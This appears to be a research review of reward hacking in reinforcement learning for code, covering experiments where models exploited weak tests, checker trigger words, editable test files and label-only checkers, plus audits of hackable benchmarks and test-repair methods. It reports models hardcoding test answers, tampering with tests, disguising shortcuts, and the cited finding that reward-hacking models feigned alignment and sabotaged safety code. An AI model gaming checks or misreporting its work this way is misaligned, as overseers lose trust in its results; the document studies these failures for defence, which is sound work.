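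In a more direct check, Zhang compared how much the log-probabilities of flagged and correct programs of similar length rose from the start to the end of training. Zhang found no extra rise for flagged programs in DeepSeek. For Llama, this held under only one way of matching lengths. Zhang hadn't kept the final Qwen models, so they couldn't be checked. The smallest differences the check could detect were about 0.001 to 0.0024 per token, so for a 100-token program, a relative gain in probability of 11 to 27% could have gone unnoticed.

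Even when the share of violations among passing programs stays flat, the violation rate among all programs can rise with the pass rate, which went up in all 15 of the main runs that trained on the original tests. In longer runs with Llama, flagged programs as a share of all programs rose by about 0.16 points per 100 steps by one method, though the interval from another method included zero. The rise came early, while the pass rate was also climbing, which resembles the simple replicator model. Zhang's evidence against amplification is therefore stronger for the violation share than for the violation rate.

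### Was there enough training to see an effect?

Judging by the published counts, 400 steps was rather little training. If the 2,821 flagged programs were 8.82% of the total, the five Qwen runs sampled about 32,000 programs, or 6,400 each. With 250 tasks, that is about 26 programs, or three groups, per task. Each run therefore returned to each task only about three times and had few opportunities to reinforce an error specific to that task.

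Results on the training tasks support the same conclusion. In the Qwen arm with the original tests, 49.97% of programs passed both suites, while 50.42% in the control arm passed the extra tests. Adding a hundred tests per task barely changed how often the model wrote correct programs, even on the tasks it trained on. The two arms may have ended up alike because training changed neither model much.

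Zhang partly addressed this by running both arms for 800 steps with DeepSeek and Llama, using three seeds for each. The preregistered sign of amplification was growth in the share of groups where every passing program was flagged. For DeepSeek, this share changed by -0.009 percentage points per 100 steps, with a 90% interval from -0.33 to +0.31. The upper end of that interval would be a rise of about 2.5 points over the whole run, from a starting level of roughly 14%, so the result is good evidence against rapid growth.

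The Llama result is much less informative. That part of the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 1.0 point per 100 steps, or eight points over the run, but would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time. Both continuations also reused the same 250 tasks, so they test longer training but not a wider range of problems.

In the Llama runs, the share of rewarded programs that were verified as wrong fell over the 800 steps. Zhang attributes this to dilution rather than to training correcting the errors. The pass rate rose quickly at the start, so the same number of wrong programs made up a smaller share of the passes. Zhang found no clear decline later in training in how often the model wrote them.

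### Scattered gaps and a single missing rule

MBPP's gaps arose by accident and differ from task to task. One task's tests might not include an empty list, and another's might not include repeated numbers. A mistake that passes one task's tests is usually not rewarded on the next task, so training has no common habit to reinforce. But a rule such as "leave the input list unchanged" could apply to hundreds of tasks. If trainers left out the test for that rule everywhere, and programs that broke it passed the other tests slightly more often, training on each of those tasks would push the model toward breaking the rule.

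Zhang didn't remove the tests for any particular rule, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of doing so. The results are good evidence that scattered gaps in the tests for short exercises have little effect on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model might recognise a pattern in what the tests miss, and longer tasks allow more ways for a program to pass the tests without meeting the full specification. Zhang names scale as the main open question.

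The models in Zhang's study already wrote programs that exploited gaps in the tests, and on the leakiest tasks almost no other programs earned reward. Zhang did not find that this exploitation grew over a fairly short period. Gupta and Joshi go further than this evidence when they class the result among errors that the model cannot exploit. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of answer checkers, more accurately cites the finding as "bounded effects".

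The experiment also needs independent confirmation. Zhang, the preprint's only author, made the design decisions and ruled on individual tasks, while language models wrote and ran the training and analysis code, drafted the text and carried out internal reviews. The preregistrations, including the failed checks, are public, as are the training logs and analysis scripts, so other researchers can recalculate the results without repeating the training.

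### Experiments on harder tasks

Other comparisons of weak and strong tests have found larger effects on accuracy. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using the same problems and settings but different tests. Test quality significantly affected the model's scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style programming problems. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that better tests helped in a controlled comparison with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) builds on the *CodeContests+* problems, whose existing tests it describes as too similar to one another. It uses a more varied set of about 200 tests per problem and reports fewer false positives and better generalisation after training.

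*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) also reports larger gains from its generated tests, but that comparison changed both the tests and the sandbox (the isolated system that runs the programs), so the tests may not account for all of the gains.

The difference from Zhang's result may come from the tasks. Competition problems often have a tempting solution that works on small examples and fails on large or unusual inputs, so a weak suite can reward the wrong algorithm. The models were also larger and had more to learn from the problems. But a model could have learned less from weak tests because they gave wrong and right programs the same reward, so higher accuracy after training on better tests doesn't show that weak tests increased violations.

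*Arctic-SWE* (2026) extends the comparison to agents that fix bugs in existing software. It describes two arms of 4,889 tasks each, one with the original test suites and one with strengthened versions, which typically added about 30 lines of test code. According to *Arctic-SWE*, the comparison suggests that what agents learn from the original suites carries over less well to new tasks. However, for about 2% of the tasks, the added test never became part of the grading. The checks on the new tests also used the unrepaired software, so they don't show how many wrong fixes the stronger suites would reject.

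## When has training increased behaviour that the checker missed?

When models were trained on MBPP's original tests, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed roughly the same. In several other experiments, training made a rewarded fault far more common, sometimes raising it from almost no answers to nearly all of them.

### A checker that looked only at labels

The experiment most like an omitted test is in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Each task gives facts about some trains, such as the colour of each car, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logic program that captures the pattern, for example "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker runs the program on the trains in the task and compares its labels with the right ones. A program that merely lists the eastbound trains by name is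 a violating program, because the task asks for a pattern in the trains' attributes, but it gets every label right.

A second checker catches such lists by renaming every train and car, leaving the colours and other attributes unchanged, and running the same program again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the checker. In the run with the label-only checker, they also tracked the reward that the renaming checker would have given. The two rewards rose together until about step 250. Then the label-only reward kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. If every answer earned either 0 or 10, that gap would mean that about 35% of answers were shortcuts. In the run with the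 renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

This is good evidence of amplification, since the shortcuts rose above their starting level only in the arm whose checker missed them. But there was only one run per checker, and the curves show reward during training rather than results on held-out tasks. Runs can differ a lot. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a model as judge in which five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A second run by Helff and colleagues might well have produced a smaller gap, or a later one.

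They also gave 1,000 of these tasks to released models and counted the answers that passed the label check but failed after renaming.

| Model | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | presumed | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumed | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumed | 0 |
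| GPT-5 | presumed | 4 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3 7B | yes | 0 each |
| Ministral-3 (three sizes) | no | 0 each |
| GPT-5 chat version, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo | presumed not | 0 each |

Helff and colleagues conclude from these counts that the shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The counts fit that conclusion but are much weaker evidence than the two training runs. The models also differ in size, data and reasoning length, and the training method of OpenAI's models is only presumed. Two OLMo models that were trained with such rewards took no shortcuts. GPT-5 mini went from no shortcuts to 83 when only its reasoning effort changed. Only 47 to 61% of the Ministral models' answers had valid syntax, so those models had fewer chances to take a shortcut.

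The most informative pair is OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer. OLMo-3.1 took 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 took none. Across all the models, 459 of the 500 shortcuts in the table came from the harder half of the tasks, where a model is less likely to find the real pattern and a list is more useful.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756. Because the right answers are known, the researchers could deliberately add one fault to a perfect checker, train against it, and still measure true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which started at roughly 20% accuracy, for 500 steps with DAPO. The table shows the percentage of 500 new questions that each trained model got right on the first attempt.

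| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting symbol | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
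| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning. A model can stop using the formatting symbol and otherwise continue as before. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic. A delay can still lower accuracy if training stops at a fixed step, as OLMo's 80.0 suggests.

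Faults that made the checker consistently accept a particular kind of wrong answer did more damage. With the 10% tolerance, accuracy rose and then plateaued. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every answer, so most groups had equal rewards and produced no update.

The two trigger words had very different effects because each came with a different style of answer. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound working. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a program and then made up its output, and their accuracy fell sharply. With sixteen attempts per question, the Qwen model rewarded for "Certainly" kept most of its ability, solving 90.0% of the questions compared with 91.0% for the model trained with the perfect checker, while the "python" model solved 4.0%.

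These patterns held across three seeds, in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and with two other training algorithms.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why some triggers were so much worse than others, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t. They calculate each answer's advantage A* from the perfect checker and average it over S_t, the set of answers that contain the trigger:

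$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

The value is positive when answers with the trigger tend to be better than average and negative when they tend to be worse.

In a group of eight answers, two correct and six wrong, the mean true reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.732 and each wrong one -0.577. A phrase that appears in one correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.732 - 0.577)/2 = +0.577, while a phrase that appears only in one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of -0.577. A checker that accepted every answer containing the first phrase would have the same error rate as one that did so for the second, since each would accept one of the six wrong answers, even though only the first phrase is associated with better-than-average answers.

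Egashira and colleagues then ran about sixty training runs with OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5 to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
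| "reason step by" | 12.8% | -0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | -0.14 | 0.89 |

The model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was half as common at the start. The model stopped using it and learned the arithmetic. The two phrases with positive conditional advantages became more common and led to plateaus.

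Average rewards help to explain this. At the start, an honest attempt succeeded about 20% of the time, whereas an answer with the trigger always earned the full reward of 1. The trigger's lead in average reward was therefore 0.8, and it would shrink to 0.1 if honest attempts reached 90% accuracy. A common trigger gets many updates while its lead is large, but a rare one may get so few that the model learns to answer correctly before the trigger spreads. A trigger that tends to accompany correct answers also gains whenever training rewards those answers, so it can spread even if it starts out rare.

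The checker's error rate before training is a poor predictor of accuracy after training. OLMo ended at 87.4% accuracy when the checker randomly accepted half of all wrong answers, but at 2% when it accepted any answer containing a phrase found in about an eighth of OLMo's answers. Egashira and colleagues also halved the checker's tolerance for nearly correct sums, so that it accepted only those above the right answer or only those below it. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start than the one with two-sided tolerance, but accuracy ended lower, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided fault taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

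A fault in the checker can also have no effect if the model rarely or never shows the missed behaviour when training starts. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that fault did not affect it.

### Faults that appear only some of the time

A test suite with a missing test accepts the same violation every time. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" fault accept only 80% of the wrong answers that contained the trigger, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run headed towards collapse at first, but began to recover after about step 100 and reached a moderate accuracy. When the fault accepted only 50% of these answers, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

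Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage. That can't be right under the definition above, because conditional advantage depends only on the true reward and so doesn't change with how often the fault fires. The likelier reason is that a correct answer again earns more than a wrong one with the trigger. When the fault always fires, both earn 1. At 80%, the wrong answer earns 0.8 on average. At 50%, it earns 0.5, so an honest attempt earns more on average once the model solves more than half the sums.

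This fits the earlier calculation that testing a common rule on only some tasks can be enough to discourage violations, as long as the model can't tell which tasks those are, though nobody has shown this for code.

Egashira and colleagues also alternated the faulty checker with the perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. It only slowed the "python" collapse, which was prevented when the perfect checker was used on one step in two. In most cases the model kept the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct working, because the perfect checker ignores the trigger. A program that reorders the caller's list can't become acceptable in this way, since the restored test rejects the reordering itself. Occasional use of a complete suite might therefore remove such a habit more thoroughly, but this experiment can't confirm it.

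### When the model can change the tests

Tampering with tests is a different fault from an omitted test, but it is a useful comparison because a single trick works on every task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles as two editable files, one for the solution and one for the tests. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the tests without solving the puzzle.

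Only two of eight models trained directly with GRPO learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before applying the same reinforcement learning. All of these examples passed the tests, but about 1.2% were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to hack when trained directly. After fine-tuning, it still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but it hacked in over 96% of its answers in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B had the same fine-tuning but never learned to hack.

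When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero. The tests were equally easy to alter in both runs, so the difference came from roughly 190 examples the model had seen beforehand. A behaviour can therefore be too rare to notice before training and still become dominant if it earns a high reward on every task.

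The hacking also spread to new tasks. On HumanEval, a model judge labelled 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing programs as hacks before any of this training and 38% after it. The hacks were mostly hardcoded answers, a different method from the one rewarded in training.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a similar spread after training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded hacks. They measured it on new programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program that follows the instructions can't pass. The model hacked 3% of these problems before training and 38% after. The rate rose only slightly on a second benchmark, which involves fixing existing software.

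### Why the MBPP result was flat

The errors on MBPP were specific to individual tasks, and each task came up only about three times in each of Zhang's runs. A habit that earned reward on every task could have been reinforced in all of a run's roughly 800 groups.

In another experiment on the same benchmark, one habit did earn reward on every problem. *The Weakest Link* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on MBPP and similar problems, with the tests visible in the prompt.

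A small model learned to copy the visible MBPP tests into its programs and passed 92% of the test problems. The experiment had no control arm with hidden tests, but it shows that a small model can learn an exploit on MBPP.

Scattered exploits were hard to learn even when researchers planted them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects this is due to the model family. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, gpt-oss-20b used about 25% of the 13 unseen kinds unprompted, compared with under 5% for Qwen 3 32B. But Khalifa and colleagues got Qwen3-8B to hack heavily by giving it examples beforehand and leaving one loophole open on every puzzle, so the model family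 can't be the whole explanation.

The cases also differ in how much reward the model can gain by exploiting the checker. Listing the trains or altering the tests succeeds even on a problem the model can't solve, so it brings much more reward than an honest attempt. On MBPP, the wrong programs were mostly ordinary attempts that happened to pass, and the model would have gained little by writing them on purpose.

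Length of training also matters. Egashira and colleagues sampled 128,000 answers per run, twenty times as many as Zhang. Their models learned to exploit the tolerance within 50 steps, but those steps alone used 12,800 answers, twice as many as a whole MBPP run. Helff and colleagues would have reported no gap if they had stopped at step 200.

Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the arithmetic faults took over in a model of 1.7 billion parameters. A larger model on harder tasks has also produced a flat result. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who did not run the MBPP experiment, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to fix bugs in real software. One arm used 512 tasks with their existing tests. The other added 493 tests across 143 of those tasks. In a sample of passing fixes, the added tests caught about a quarter of the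 wrong ones. Each arm used three seeds and 80 training steps.

Among agents trained without the added tests, about 19% of the passing fixes on the 143 tasks would have failed those tests, and this share stayed level throughout training. Agents trained with the added tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often in the two seeds that Zhang and colleagues compared. Scores on two held-out benchmarks differed by -0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between seeds. Here too, the gaps in the tests differed from task to task and training was short, with each task used two or three times. The added tests also missed three-quarters of the wrong fixes, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a complete suite would have done.

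### Where a common omitted rule would fall

Breaking a rule that applies to many tasks, such as "leave the input list unchanged", partly resembles the behaviour in both groups of experiments. It could become a general habit, like listing the trains, but it usually doesn't make a failing program pass, so the habit may earn little or no extra reward.

In the simple replicator model, a habit spreads much faster when its reward advantage is larger. Suppose a habit starts at 1% of answers and earns 0.6 more reward on average than the alternative. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies its odds by e^{0.06}, so it reaches half of all answers after about 77 updates. If it earns only 0.05 more, this takes about 920 updates.

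The unchecked rules most at risk of being broken are therefore those that make the tests harder to pass. A ban on certain operations, a limit on memory or a requirement to validate every input can each reduce the reward of a program that follows it. When following a rule doesn't reduce the reward, programs that follow it and programs that break it score the same, so the model's existing habits matter more.

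A limited search of preprints found no experiment that removes the tests for one named rule and then trains a model on the remaining tests. The train experiment comes closest, because its label-only checker left the same requirement untested on every task.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) studied a related case with agents that carry out system administration and customer service tasks. The agents' rules include checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that was just refused. Agents rewarded only for the outcome completed the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for each violation brought violations close to zero with little loss of task success. On a benchmark of real shell commands, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 3.71 harmful actions per episode with the outcome reward and 0.66 with the penalty.

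This shows that a model rewarded only for the outcome can still break common rules almost all the time, but it doesn't show that training increased the rule-breaking. Li and Shi say the penalty raised the share of clean episodes from near zero, so the agents may have broken the rules just as often before training. Their full method also adds rewards for compliance and a few demonstrations of it, so the two arms differ in more than the penalty.

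Trainers can also apply such rules when they select examples for fine-tuning. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes leaving out agent runs that succeeded but broke a policy. In 26 of 71 such runs, however, the rule checks had wrongly refused legitimate actions. An experiment on a named rule would first need to rule out such errors, or its control arm would penalise compliant programs.

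### Can rewarded mistakes lead to wider misbehaviour?

Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in settings unrelated to those tasks, according to Khalifa and colleagues' summary of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The models feigned agreement with their training goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code related to safety.

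Zhang points out that the wrong programs on MBPP lack the "cheating semantics" behind that result, but does not test whether this prevents the effect. It plausibly could, because a program that tampers with its own tests is recognisably cheating, and rewarding it may teach a model to behave as a cheat would. A program that calls `.sort` on the caller's list looks like ordinary code, so rewarding it might only teach the model to handle inputs carelessly.

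However, the reward doesn't depend on the model's intent. If reasoning about which rules are likely to be tested also helps a model pass the remaining tests, training will favour that reasoning, and an oversight could become deliberate. Some of the answers Helff and colleagues collected hint at this. GPT-5 once phrased its list of names as a general rule, which looks like concealment, though they acknowledge that their method can't show whether a model found a shortcut by reasoning.

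The two-arm experiment could answer the question if the experimenter also ran the same evaluations for deception and sabotage on the models from both arms after training. The experimenter could then compare the models' reasoning from the start and end of training to see whether references to missing tests had become more common, and whether any wider misbehaviour appeared only in the runs where they had.

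## How common are missing tests, and can they be found and repaired?

Estimates of how often test suites accept wrong programs range from about 1% to almost 60%. They differ mainly in who looked for the wrong programs and what counted as wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports several of these estimates, obtained with similar methods, which makes the causes of the differences easier to separate.

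The main part of the audit uses 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose tasks come from bug reports (*issues*) in open-source Python projects. Each task includes the developers' own fix, called the *reference*, and tests that it passes. Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference, and asked for patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. A script then ran each passing patch and the reference on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the reference on at least one input.

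Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, found an incorrect patch that passed the tests for 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, averaged over three runs. One patch, for code that should return the contents of a block of memory, passed even though it always returned the word "memoryview".

Rajan also examined records of coding agents that were trying to solve the issue rather than evade it. SWE-smith's developers had kept 5,016 such records for their training set because the final patches passed the tests, and had fine-tuned a model on them. Rajan checked 873 of these, one per task, and 485 from a second training set, R2E-Gym. Both samples excluded patches whose text matched the reference patch.

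| Programs examined | Differs from the reference on some input | Differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Search by Sonnet 4 (share of 49 tasks) | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Search by Sonnet 5.5 (share of 49 tasks) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| The same, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |
| SWE-smith training records (share of 873) | 60.7% | 19.4% |
| R2E-Gym training records (share of 485) | about 76% | 16.7% |

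The first two rows differ because a stronger model finds more ways to pass the same tests, so the rate depends on the model as well as the test suite. Whether the model sees the excerpt also affects the rate. Without it, 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches were the reference fix, either because the shortest passing patch is often the right one or because the model had memorised the fix. A model in training doesn't see the reference, so 32.0% is closer to its situation. The first version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because it included three tasks on which every passing patch was the reference fix.

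The two columns differ because a patch can depart from the reference on an input the issue never mentions, without breaking any stated rule. Even a difference on a described input may be harmless. A model reviewed the 169 such differences in SWE-smith and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 to be harmless (a different order or format, for example) and 18 to be unclear. Those 60 are 6.9% of the 873 patches. A second model confirmed 56 of them and judged another 32 to be wrong, so the share is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labelled these cases. Of the figures here, the share judged to be wrong fixes comes closest to a rate of violating programs.

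Two of the wrong fixes in R2E-Gym passed their tests and went into the training set as examples of good work. In one task, the setting `wild_domain=False` should stop a website's cookie from applying to all of its subdomains, but the agent's patch still set the cookie for every subdomain. In the other, according to the issue, servers were rejecting the `oauth_version` value that a program sent when it logged in on a user's behalf. The patched program still sent that value.

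Rates are lower in some newer collections. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan found wrong fixes in 9 of 384 rewarded attempts, or 2.3%. For two of the nine, the tests checked only unrelated changes the developers had made at the same time, so a patch that ignored the issue earned full reward. Among 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, another benchmark of software tasks, the rate was 0.9%. That rate is a lower bound because a patch counted only if it differed on a stated requirement and three model reviews called it wrong. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts using a different rule and different models.

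### Larger programs leave more untested

Most of the patches in these audits are small, but Zhao and colleagues compared tasks ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The tasks' visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them, as the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests separately cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test may need all three in one query.

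The largest gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in task size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

One reason is that the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900. The visible test suites stayed about the same size, averaging 53 tests for the shortest tasks and 54 for the longest, so the gap might be smaller if the suites grew with the programs.

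Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features that worked alone failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had created. Selection by visible tests could also discard better work. The run that produced the lookup-table "compiler" had earlier produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the lookup table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, though it passed none of the hidden ones.

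### Tests that reject correct programs

Adding tests can catch more incorrect programs, but a test can also reject a correct one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention.

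One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, which was named only in the developers' own solution, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Another task described one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three bugs. Because OpenAI chose tasks that its model did not reliably solve, 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, the 82 faulty ones would still make up 16% of the 500.

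In training, a model gets no reward from a test like this for following the specification, but it can get one for remembering the original software. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, which involved the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter with that name in version 4.1.

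In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated pipeline identified 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and engineers identified 249. Tests that checked too little were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks according to the pipeline and 9.4% according to the engineers.

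Rajan's later results suggest that these low figures miss many gaps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, and released the result as version 2. Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch, for a security option that should reject untrusted arguments, rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. OpenAI's screening drew on model attempts and records of their failures, which tend to reveal unfair tests. A missing test causes no failure, so an auditor has to examine the programs that pass.

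### Finding the gaps

The simplest way to find missing tests is to list the stated rules and, next to each one, the tests that would fail if a program broke it. For `top_scores`, rules 1 and 2 have two tests each and rule 3 has none.

*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) automates part of this for competition problems. A language model turns the limits stated in a problem, such as "n is between 1 and 50", into code that checks whether an input is valid. The model then writes a program that generates ordinary, extreme and complicated inputs, and a reference solution produces the expected outputs. With the best model, the resulting test suites caught 95.6% of a set of wrong solutions, while the original tests caught 89.3%. Language models wrote those solutions, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of mistake.

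*Themis* extracts rules about inputs and tests them by comparing outputs, so it would write many more tests for `top_scores` but none for rule 3. Whoever lists the rules has to ask what breaking each one would change, which might be the returned value, the caller's data, a file, or the time and memory used.

#### Variants that break one rule

A rule can have a test and still be unprotected, because the test's input may not expose a violation. *Mutation testing* checks for this. The tester starts from a correct program, writes variants that each break one rule, and runs the suite on them. A variant that passes every test has *survived*, which indicates a gap in the suite.

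From program A, a tester could make a variant that ranks the lowest scores first, which breaks rule 1. Program C breaks rule 2 by ignoring names, and program B breaks rule 3 by sorting the caller's list. There is another natural way to break rule 3:

```python
# Program D
def top_scores(records, k):
    records.sort(key=lambda r: r[0])
    ranked = sorted(records, key=lambda r: r[1], reverse=True)
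    return ranked[:k]
```

Program D sorts the caller's list by name, then returns a copy sorted by score. Python's sort keeps records with equal scores in their existing order, so ties come out alphabetically and the returned copy is always right. But the first sort leaves the caller's own list in alphabetical order.

B and D both survive the four original tests. The fifth test, which compares the list before and after the call, catches B but not D. Its list contains Ana and then Ben, which is already alphabetical, so D leaves it as it was. A better test uses a list that is in order neither by name nor by score, in either direction:

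```python
records = [("Cy", 7), ("Ana", 5), ("Ben", 9)]
before = list(records)
top_scores(records, 2)
assert records == before
```

| Program | Rule it breaks | Four original tests | Fifth test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | passes | passes | passes |
| Lowest scores first | 1 | fails three | passes | passes |
| C | 2 | fails two | passes | passes |
| B | 3 | passes | fails | fails |
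| D | 3 | passes | passes | fails |

Each variant should break only one rule. A program that sorted the caller's list by score alone would fail the tests for rule 2, which would hide the missing test for rule 3. The tester also has to confirm that any variant that passes all the tests does break its rule. A version of A that copies the list and then calls `.sort` on the copy passes them all because it is correct.

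The same idea works on outputs. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as scaling them, shuffling rows or deleting values, and ran the 780 damaged outputs through the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong or less precise than the task required. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum of each table, so it gave full reward when every location was missing.

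#### Searching for wrong programs

Mutation testing finds a missing test only if someone thought to break the rule that the test would check. Searching for wrong programs that pass, as Rajan did, can find other gaps. A simple way to do this is to sample programs from the untrained model, as in the MBPP experiment. The searches and checks on the 49 SWE-bench tasks cost about $14 in model fees.

But a search finds only the exploits that the searching model can write. Rajan's attacks on the scientific tasks didn't exploit any of the five loose graders. An attacker looks for a shortcut to a passing answer, and a grader that accepts a number a third too large may not offer one. Such a grader still rewards a wrong answer if a model produces one by accident.

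*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes UTRL, a method that trains one model to write programs and another to write tests that expose faults in them. UTRL first discards every test that a known correct solution fails. The test writer's main reward is the share of sampled programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests, so if four of six programs fail, the reward is 0.667.

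A second part of the reward depends on the share of tests that are valid. The test writer could maximise that share by submitting a single trivial test, so Lee and colleagues divide the number of valid tests by at least a fixed minimum. After the program writer had trained against the first tests, the main reward fell from 0.626 to 0.375, and further training of the test writer raised it to 0.447. A third round brought little further improvement. UTRL's tests, like those of *Themis*, are pairs of inputs and outputs, so they would miss B and D.

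#### Fuzzing the checker

*Fuzzing* means running software on many generated inputs to find errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to checkers, whose inputs are the model's answers. Ray generated wrong programs of known types, such as programs that hardcode answers to the visible tests or print the expected answer instead of returning it, and scored each one with a loose checker and a strict one. Each program that only the loose checker accepts shows a specific fault to fix in that checker.

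The loosest code checker, which ran only the visible tests and accepted printed text as an answer, passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring a returned value reduced that to 26, and also running hidden tests reduced it to zero.

That zero applies only to the wrong programs Ray generated, all for short exercises. Fuzzing also requires someone to build the strict checker first, so it is better at finding faults in the scoring software than at discovering an untested rule. The generated answers should include correct ones too, because a broken checker can reject every wrong answer. An existing checker for JSON (a data format) accepted none of Ray's 80 wrong answers, but it had failed to parse any of them.

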